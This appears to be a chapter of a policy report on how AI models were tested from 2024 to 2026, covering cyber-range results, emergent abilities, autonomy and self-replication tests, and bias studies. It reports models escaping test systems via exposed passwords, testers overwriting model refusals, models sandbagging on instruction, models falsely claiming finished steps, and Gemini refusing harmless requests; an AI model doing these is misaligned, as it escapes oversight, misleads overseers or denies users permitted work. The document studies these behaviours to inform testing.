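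AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, counted in the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models then exceeded that projection too.

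Some of the measured progress comes from better testing. In one experiment, AISI raised an existing model's score by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the instructions and tools around it. The expert-level tests of 2026 also let models work through up to 20 times as much text as the apprentice-level tests did. These changes make it harder to say how much the models themselves improved, but attackers can make the same changes.

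Individual challenges don't test the main difficulty of a real attack, which is linking dozens of steps across many machines. In 2025, models still mostly failed at the second of nine stages on one of AISI's early ranges. A later range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. The May results in the table come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

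| Test range | Reported | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
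| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was a much harder target, with stronger security controls. AISI designed it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of British intelligence that helps organisations defend themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find routes the designers did not know about. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer".

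The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence of reliability. If its true success rate were below about 78%, that would happen less than 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, under conditions that favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

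Results on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### Attacks outside the tests

For a long time, test scores rose without a matching visible rise in real attacks. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described attackers' use of autonomous agents as early experimentation, not yet seen at scale and limited by unreliability. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at a record pace, but there was still no matching jump in attacks. Some of the clearest cases of models breaking into real systems that summer happened by accident during security evaluations.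 Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

That changed in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining automated tools, built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Testing and safeguards at the leading labs do little against open models, but the labs can act against resellers. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

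### How the judgements of 2024 have aged

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described hackers' use of AI as a gain in productivity, and that description remains surprisingly accurate. The attacks of late 2026 still exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC still recommends basic precautions, much as Microsoft did. But productivity has mattered more than the word suggests, because an attacker who works faster and more cheaply can also attack many more targets.

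OpenAI's conclusion that its models offered only limited help with cyberattacks was probably right about GPT-4, but it is now out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra model had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

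Fang and colleagues were right that better planning would make agents stronger. Their finding that models were far worse at discovering flaws than at exploiting them no longer holds. Mythos Preview could do both on AISI's ranges, and the security expert Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), expected that much serious flaw-finding would soon consist of pointing an agent at a program's code and asking it to find flaws. Models have also become much better at exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of the flaws in *ExploitGym*, a 2026 collection many times larger than the 2024 set of 15.

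Rohlf's criticisms of the two studies still hold, but his wider conclusion was out of date within two years. He had called it a "false narrative" that AI models were dangerous for cyber security and needed controls, though he limited this claim to the models of the day.

He also expected AI to help defenders far more than attackers, but the evidence on that is mixed. Defenders have certainly gained. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes how the British government has used frontier models to search its own public code for flaws, and Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as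 a result.

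## Capabilities and behaviour that developers did not foresee

In 2024 many researchers worried about abilities that nobody had thought to test for, as well as known risks such as help with weapons or hacking. Developers could predict quite accurately how much better a larger model would be on average, but not which specific tasks it could do. Users could also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools and instructions. Both problems were reasons to test models before release and again afterwards, but they were weaker reasons for outsiders to do the testing.

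### Predictable averages

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights). Average loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law:

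L(N) = (K / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and K is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 16%, whatever the starting size. The formula applies when a model has enough data and training time to make use of its size. Similar formulas hold for data and computing power. These "laws" are patterns in measurements that may not continue, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually.

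The curves let a company estimate how good a large model would be before paying to train it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this made large models a less risky investment and so sped up their development. The paper came from Anthropic, and Kaplan and several of his earlier co-authors helped write it.

But average loss is a poor guide to any one skill. Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion.

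### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Accuracy stays close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

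Experts could easily misread why a model failed. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it was shown a single example first, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's later model PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, clearly beat chance without such a redesign, which showed that GPT-3 had failed because it was too small.

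Size was not the only factor. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while two older models, each more than twice its size, did not. Better training data may be the reason. Choosing which models to test by size or computing power, as AISI partly planned to do, could therefore miss smaller models with abilities that larger ones lack.

Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as useful skills. They listed inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content among the possibilities.

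### The reply that the marking creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

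| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens but more than triples the share of perfect answers. A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no change as accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and then a steep climb, while one who counts wrong tokens sees steady improvement throughout. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is not true in practice, but GPT-3's results had roughly the shape it predicts.

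Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect, even though each answer is a single choice. A model usually gets a point if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. With four options, it can go from wrong to right when the right option's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's multiplication and addition by counting wrong tokens, the sudden jumps in ability disappeared. The jumps also disappeared under strict scoring when the researchers added many more questions, which showed that the small models were occasionally right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two strict scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed jumps. The researchers also made simple image models appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

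Safety tests can also miss a capability if they include too few questions. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has about a 90% chance of failing every question in a 100-question test. The tester would then record a score of zero, but an attacker who could try thousands of times would probably succeed.

### What remains of the claim

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. On six tasks, they found that loss improved steadily with size among small models whose accuracy was still no better than guessing. But they could not use this trend to predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

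Later work has also questioned the smoother measures. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a four-option test in which each option is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses this kind of comparison to argue that a smooth curve can hide the point at which a model starts to master a task. It found that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures.

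A different explanation for the supposed new abilities is that large models are mostly better at learning a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the abilities to this kind of learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On that view, whether a model seems to have an ability depends heavily on how the tester prompts it.

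The debate has since moved towards a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, attributes some, but not all, of the reported jumps to the choice of measure. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and within single training runs. They still have no general way to tell which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

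### Does a smooth curve make models safer?

Schaeffer suggested to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every reported jump, their argument is only partly reassuring, because harm usually depends on whether the whole answer is correct. A program that exploits a security flaw either works or fails, and one with 90% of its tokens right will probably fail. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore close to the right measure of danger, though it may be poor for forecasting. If the chance of writing a working attack rises from 11% to 90% between one model and the next, defenders face a sudden increase in risk, even when accuracy per token has improved smoothly.

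The reply does offer a way to predict such a jump. A developer could measure accuracy per token in a series of small models, extend the curve to the planned model and convert the result into a success rate. But the conversion magnifies small errors. For an answer of 100 tokens, an accuracy of 0.97 per token gives a success rate of 5%, while 0.99 gives 37%. The developer also has to know which task to measure, so the method cannot predict an ability nobody has thought of.

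Outsiders also have more difficulty making this kind of forecast, because it requires access to smaller models from the same family and preferably to the probabilities they assign to each token. Schaeffer and colleagues could not run PaLM or two of the other models with claimed jumps in capability, because the companies kept them private. Their argument strengthens the case for giving outside testers deeper access than ordinary customers get.

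### What users can add to a finished model

A model can also become more capable without changing, because people learn to use it better. GPT-4 seemed to score 42.5% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but researchers later reached 84.3% with better methods. The figures come from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

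Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model, which can involve writing better prompts, giving the model tools and training it further. Agents also need a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. According to the interim report, many such methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so these gains were equivalent to between one and two years of growth. Anyone with access to a model can apply these methods after it has passed its tests, for far less than the cost of training a new one.

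Testers also cannot rule out a method because it did not help an earlier model. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

For these reasons, a test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to. A failure shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and number of tries it was given. Unless leaked answers have inflated it, a score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and how close it is to the model's actual ability depends on how much effort testers put into eliciting that ability.

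In spring 2024, AISI tested its scaffold on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants. It scored 25%, while the best published system scored 32%. Scaffolds kept improving, and AISI later found that the best ones in late 2024 raised success on a set of software problems by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed by December 2025, but AISI could not determine why.

Tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do, but dismissing every reassuring result for that reason would make testing pointless. Testers can make these results more informative by putting in more effort than a likely attacker would, and by choosing tasks much easier than the ones they fear the model could do. If the model still fails, that is some evidence that it is safe, at least for a while.

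### What the experts agreed on in May 2024

The interim report was the broadest attempt that year to establish what scientists agreed on. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired a group of 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. AISI supplied the secretariat, but the experts controlled the content.

The report took no position on whether abilities emerge suddenly as models scale. It acknowledged that overall performance improves predictably with scale and that researchers had documented abilities that seemed to appear suddenly, though some of these look gradual under other measures. It remained an open question whether anyone could forecast a new model's specific abilities, and how far ahead.

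The experts disagreed most about the pace of progress, which some expected to be slow and others rapid or extremely rapid. Much of the disagreement came from how they interpreted the same rising test scores. One camp thought the scores showed real gains in understanding and reasoning, so more computing power and modest new ideas might take AI to human level on most mental tasks. The other thought the systems still lacked essentials such as causal reasoning and common sense, and that only rare and unpredictable breakthroughs would supply them.

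Loss of control means a future in which society can no longer constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly doing harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) describes in its executive summary a broad consensus among experts that the systems of the time could not cause this. The experts disagreed about how plausible it was for later systems, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

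The report was firmer about testing. It found that developers understood little about how their own models worked, and that tests were spot checks that often missed hazards and could overstate or understate a model's capabilities. It also found that companies often did not give independent auditors the access they needed for a rigorous assessment.

The report did not address policy, so it did not call for external testing. It still helped people who did, because both those who feared extreme risks and those who thought them far-fetched had endorsed its account of how poor the existing tests were.

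### Models acting on their own

An unexpected ability matters more if the model can act on it without help. The Alignment Research Center ran the best-known early test of this on GPT-4 in 2023. The team behind the test later became METR, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes its methods in detail.

Kinniment and colleagues were looking for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with this ability could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when something went wrong. The researchers thought the harm such a model could do would be very hard to limit, since its copies could pay for more copies and work on improving themselves.

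The researchers built four agents. Three used GPT-4, one of them a version that OpenAI had given to outside testers before release, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to tricking a student volunteer into giving up a university login. All were meant to be easier than surviving alone on the internet. This was a sensible response to the lower-bound problem, because an agent that fails at the easier parts of that challenge is unlikely to manage all of it.

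A human overseer watched every run, intercepted any phishing emails and played the student. When a model refused to continue, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". The aim was to measure what the model could do if it were willing.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no help, but it researched a different person with the same name as the target and based its email on what it found. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own.

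The team was careful not to overstate that conclusion. It ran each combination of agent and task only once, for 48 runs in all, so the test could easily have missed things the agents could do some of the time. The team had not trained the models further, and expected that doing so could produce much more competent agents. The results also did not offer good assurance about a next generation with, for example, 100 times the effective compute, unless someone also tested that model partway through its training. Only a developer can arrange such a test, so it requires more from the developer than access to the finished model.

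In spring 2024, AISI tested models on some of METR's tasks, which it sorted by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux computer, would take less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Two of the public models completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks, and another completed less than 10%. No model completed a long task, though some reached the first milestones.

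When the models failed short tasks, they had often made small slips, such as syntax errors in their code. AISI found that on long tasks they began with good plans but did not test their work enough or correct early mistakes. Sometimes they reported finishing steps that they had not finished.

The arithmetic of the ten-token answer helps explain the contrast between short and long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed, an agent that gets 95% of steps right will finish 8% of the time. At 99% it will finish 61% of the time. An agent that can notice and fix its mistakes does better, but the models of 2024 were bad at this. A fairly small gain in reliability at each step could therefore bring a large and sudden gain on long tasks.

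AISI raised this possibility in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month. AISI's chair wrote that many current concerns were about models that worked like "a more advanced, uncensored version of search", but that agents might help people carry out real-world actions that had been beyond them. AISI was uncertain what models would be able to do by the end of 2025. It also disclosed that it had already tested one unnamed frontier model before release.

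In 2024, researchers found that leading models sometimes deceived people in artificial test situations. The most prominent results came after OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August, so they can explain later worries better than they can explain the agreements.

### Testing before release and again after changes

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues called for developers to improve their red-teaming to find harms before deployment, and for governments to support a system of outside audits. Kinniment and colleagues also recommended tests during training. The interim report noted that governance has to account for improvements made after training. At Bletchley, governments had already discussed external evaluation before and after release.

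A pre-release test result goes out of date when someone trains the model further, connects it to new tools or puts it in a new product. An early case was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, which in effect gave them access to the full model. Tests that covered only the fantasy game would have missed this.

Repeated testing is difficult to organise. A developer knows when it has changed its own model, but not about every tool its customers build. There were also few government testers. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and each retest would leave them less time to test something new.

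The developer is in the best position to forecast a model's abilities and to look for them early, because it has the small models, the partly trained versions and the computing power. But Ganguli and colleagues argued that academic and government researchers bring a wider range of expertise and are less driven by profit. People with different backgrounds will also try things that a company's staff would not.

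The institutes' plans made only limited use of that advantage because they concentrated on dangers that someone had already named, which left out unforeseen abilities. Ganguli and colleagues had suggested tools that search for new abilities as well as tests for known ones. The institutes partly addressed this gap by testing the general software skills of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, since many different dangers depend on those skills.

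### What later measurements found

The full *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), by 96 experts, noted in its foreword that many companies were now investing in AI agents, systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight.

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks in AISI's autonomy tests that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. The spring 2024 tests, in which models failed at long tasks, described those models accurately but were a poor guide to models released a year later.

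In its cyber tests, AISI tracks task length, which changes more smoothly than a success rate. It follows the method of METR, which defines the measure as the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. This is in the spirit of Schaeffer and colleagues' advice, because the measure can show progress from ten-minute to one-hour tasks even while a model scores zero on four-hour tasks. METR found that the length was growing in many fields, including mathematics and competitive programming.

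But forecasts based on a smooth measure can still be wrong. AISI soon shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7. Anyone who had planned on the first figure would have prepared for eightfold growth over two years, whereas the second implies roughly 34-fold growth.

Some researchers hope that signs inside the models will give earlier warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent, including using a continuous score, varying the prompts, and looking for internal signs that change before the visible jump. Such signs could give testers time to prepare, but they are not yet dependable because internal mechanisms and outward behaviour can change in different patterns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

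Models have also come closer to the self-replication ability that Kinniment and colleagues looked for in 2023. Their success rate on AISI's tests of the skills needed for self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, so this rate is not the chance that a model could copy itself across the internet against resistance. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to self-replicate.

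AISI also found that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, when told to, though again it had not seen them do so unprompted. If a model sandbagged on its own, extra effort by testers might not bring its score closer to its true ability. Outside testers were looking for sandbagging when OpenAI let them read GPT-5's reasoning.

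## Discrimination, elections and faked media

In 2024, people were already using AI to imitate the US president and to make sexual images of real women, and researchers found that language models judged people by their dialect. The public heard much more about these harms than about weapons made with a chatbot's help or models that copy themselves, which were still worries about the future. Anthropic and the British government had both named discrimination and elections as subjects for outside testing, but the two institutes left them out of their first joint tests. The most likely reason is that the institutes put the most severe risks first, especially those that governments had special knowledge of.

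### Faked voices and faked bodies

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice like President Biden's. The message falsely suggested that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November, as WBUR (2024) reported. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. He had paid a magician to make the recording.

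The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, ordered Kramer to pay $6 million that September, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024). When the FCC proposed the penalty in May, it was the agency's first involving generative AI, Fortune (2024) reported. But the FCC (2024) alleged "spoofing", or falsifying the number a call appears to come from, so a caller who used a human impressionist could have faced the same fine. The company that carried the calls settled with the FCC. Kramer also faced criminal charges in New Hampshire, where a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

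Tests of a leading chatbot would not have prevented the calls, which needed only a voice-cloning tool and a phone company to carry them.

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to take "reasonable precautions" against election fakes, according to PBS (2024). The number of signatories later rose to 27.

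The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing fake audio, video and images that imitate candidates or officials, or that mislead people about how to vote. It does not cover written text, which is most of what a chatbot produces, or models meant mainly for business customers. The companies promised to assess their own models, work towards labelling AI-made files and look for deceptive material on their platforms. They also promised to keep talking to academics and civil society groups, but did not offer to let them test anything. The White House commitments of July 2023 had mentioned external red-teaming. The accord's promises ran only "through 2024".

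Sexual deepfakes drew a slower response, mostly from lawmakers. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, sets the same deadline. It also bans making or supplying "nudification tools", which make a clothed person appear naked, according to the UK government. Both laws target people who misuse AI and the services they use, and neither depends on testing a frontier model.

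### Gemini's images

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for generating pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, including some of racially diverse Nazis, and Google paused the feature. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

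Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice-president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience the problem was "mostly due to not thorough testing". Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but did not say that outsiders would do any of it.

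Google had been trying to correct a real fault, the stereotyping in image models. Developers can correct for it too little as well as too much. Earlier that month, the UK AI Safety Institute reported that it had repeated a study of these stereotypes and still found them in newer models. When asked for "a poor white person", some still drew mostly people who were not white.

### A test for hidden prejudice

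Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied AI bias using text in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They borrowed a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up".

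The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to continuations such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The sentences never mentioned race. Since both versions of a tweet meant the same thing, any difference had to come from the dialect. They also used tweets in the two dialects with different meanings, which was more realistic because dialect often goes along with what people write about, but made it harder to isolate the effect of dialect. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

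The models then judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The gap in convictions appeared in all four model families that could take that test, and the gap in death sentences appeared in four of five.

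No court decides cases this way, and 10 of the 12 models were already old. The percentages also combine the matched and unmatched tweets, so some of the gap may reflect differences in what people wrote about. However, Hofmann and colleagues found broadly consistent results for the two sets.

The more important result for testers came from comparing GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The researchers took the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans and averaged their ratings on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

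| What the model was given | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Answers to the direct question suggest that OpenAI had solved the problem, but the dialect test shows no significant change. A developer can remove the faults its own tests measure and leave the rest, which is a good argument for testers who choose their own questions.

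*Nature* published the study in August 2024 as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The problem has persisted. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that extra training reduced the bias for some traits when a model judged one tweet at a time, but that the gains were unreliable when it compared both dialect versions. The bias may be partly due to how developers prepare their models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that filters remove much African American English from training data, and that the models developers use to score answers during training often score it lower.

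AISI ran its own bias test, in which it wrote profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, acting as each teenager's friend, to recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. These results cover a single profile, and AISI prepared the work as a demonstration for the Bletchley summit. Still, the work showed that a government institute could test for bias in career advice, which affects what people earn.

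### What the institutes tested instead

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its plans for the new institute, listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the early priorities for testing. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) named election integrity, harmful discrimination and national security as subjects that needed outside oversight.

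The joint tests that autumn covered only the last of these in any depth. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber security and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. NIST (2024) lists biology, cyber and software for OpenAI's o1.

### Testing a model apart from its use

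The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already argued in *Safety first?* (May 2024) that such tests would miss much of the harm. The institute drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in other industries. Regulators know fairly well how people will use drugs and car engines, but a general-purpose model can go into almost any product, so its safety is not a fixed property that can be measured in a laboratory. Small changes to the product can also override the safety features of the model inside it. The institute added that existing methods were particularly bad at assessing effects on minority communities.

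It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test products where people use them. It also wanted new laws letting AISI and those regulators demand access to models and block dangerous releases. One of its examples was voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud.

The Gemini case supports this argument. The fault came from how Google had tuned one product feature, which Raghavan described as separate from the company's underlying models. A test of those models alone could easily have missed it.

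The evidence on bias is less favourable to the argument. Hofmann and colleagues and AISI both found large differences by giving models a few sentences, without testing a product. Such tests can reveal a tendency but not how many people it hurts, which depends, for example, on whether employers use the model to sort applications and whether anyone checks its decisions.

How much a model helps with weapons also depends on how people use it, so researchers ran trials with people to test this. AISI later took the same approach to political and social influence. Its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*, and the institute still features them on its home page in late 2026. Harms that depend on use are slower to test, which matters when a tester has a model for only a few weeks before release. DSIT had expected from the start that some of this testing would happen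 after release, using reports of real incidents. This helps explain why the joint tests left out bias and elections, but it does not justify leaving them untested.

### Pass marks, politics and expertise

Testers also lack an agreed standard for many social harms. For example, nobody can say exactly what mix of faces a request for "football players" should produce. But this explains less than it seems to, because some cases have an obvious standard, such as treating two tweets with the same meaning the same way. The institutes also tested biology without an agreed threshold for dangerous uplift, and they tested safeguards even though NIST concedes in its account of the Claude test that "what qualifies as a harmful request is often subjective".

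Politics does not explain the narrowing of testing well, despite the anger over Gemini, because the narrowing began before the worst of the argument. AISI published its testing plan on 9 February 2024, about two weeks before Google paused the Gemini feature. In the plan, AISI described the careers test but did not list bias among its priorities for testing before release. It said its next work on society would concentrate on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. The joint tests of Claude and o1 also took place while Biden was still president. Officials may still have been glad to avoid a contentious subject.

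The AI Security Institute's own explanation of its priorities fits the evidence better. About a year after its founding, it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had chosen "critical risks with the greatest potential for harm" and favoured subjects where government had special expertise and where it would not repeat other people's work. By then its societal impacts team was also studying criminal misuse. Anthropic had proposed a similar division of labour in March. It identified national security as the area where outside tests already seemed useful and suited to governments, and expected companies and universities to develop most other tests.

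Universities could do some of this work. Hofmann and colleagues found dialect bias without needing an unreleased model, although OpenAI's restrictions limited the probabilities they could get from GPT-4. But expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the institutes also tested software skills, which matter to several severe risks and can be tested without state secrets.

There is a good case for putting severe risks first when testers are few. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, changing the model would not undo the damage, whereas Google could stop Gemini from generating pictures of people as soon as it saw the problem. Separate laws and regulators also cover discrimination and election fraud.

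But in 2024 the evidence that models discriminate was much firmer than the evidence that they help people make weapons. Small biases also add up. If an organisation used a model for 100,000 decisions about people, a gap of 6.6 percentage points, like the one in the imaginary trials, would amount to 6,600 decisions. The people affected might never find out. AISI's priorities were reasonable for a small team with a few weeks before each release, but they do not justify having no public body test leading models for bias.

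### From safety to security

The British government made the narrowing official on 14 February 2025, when it renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle still wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves.

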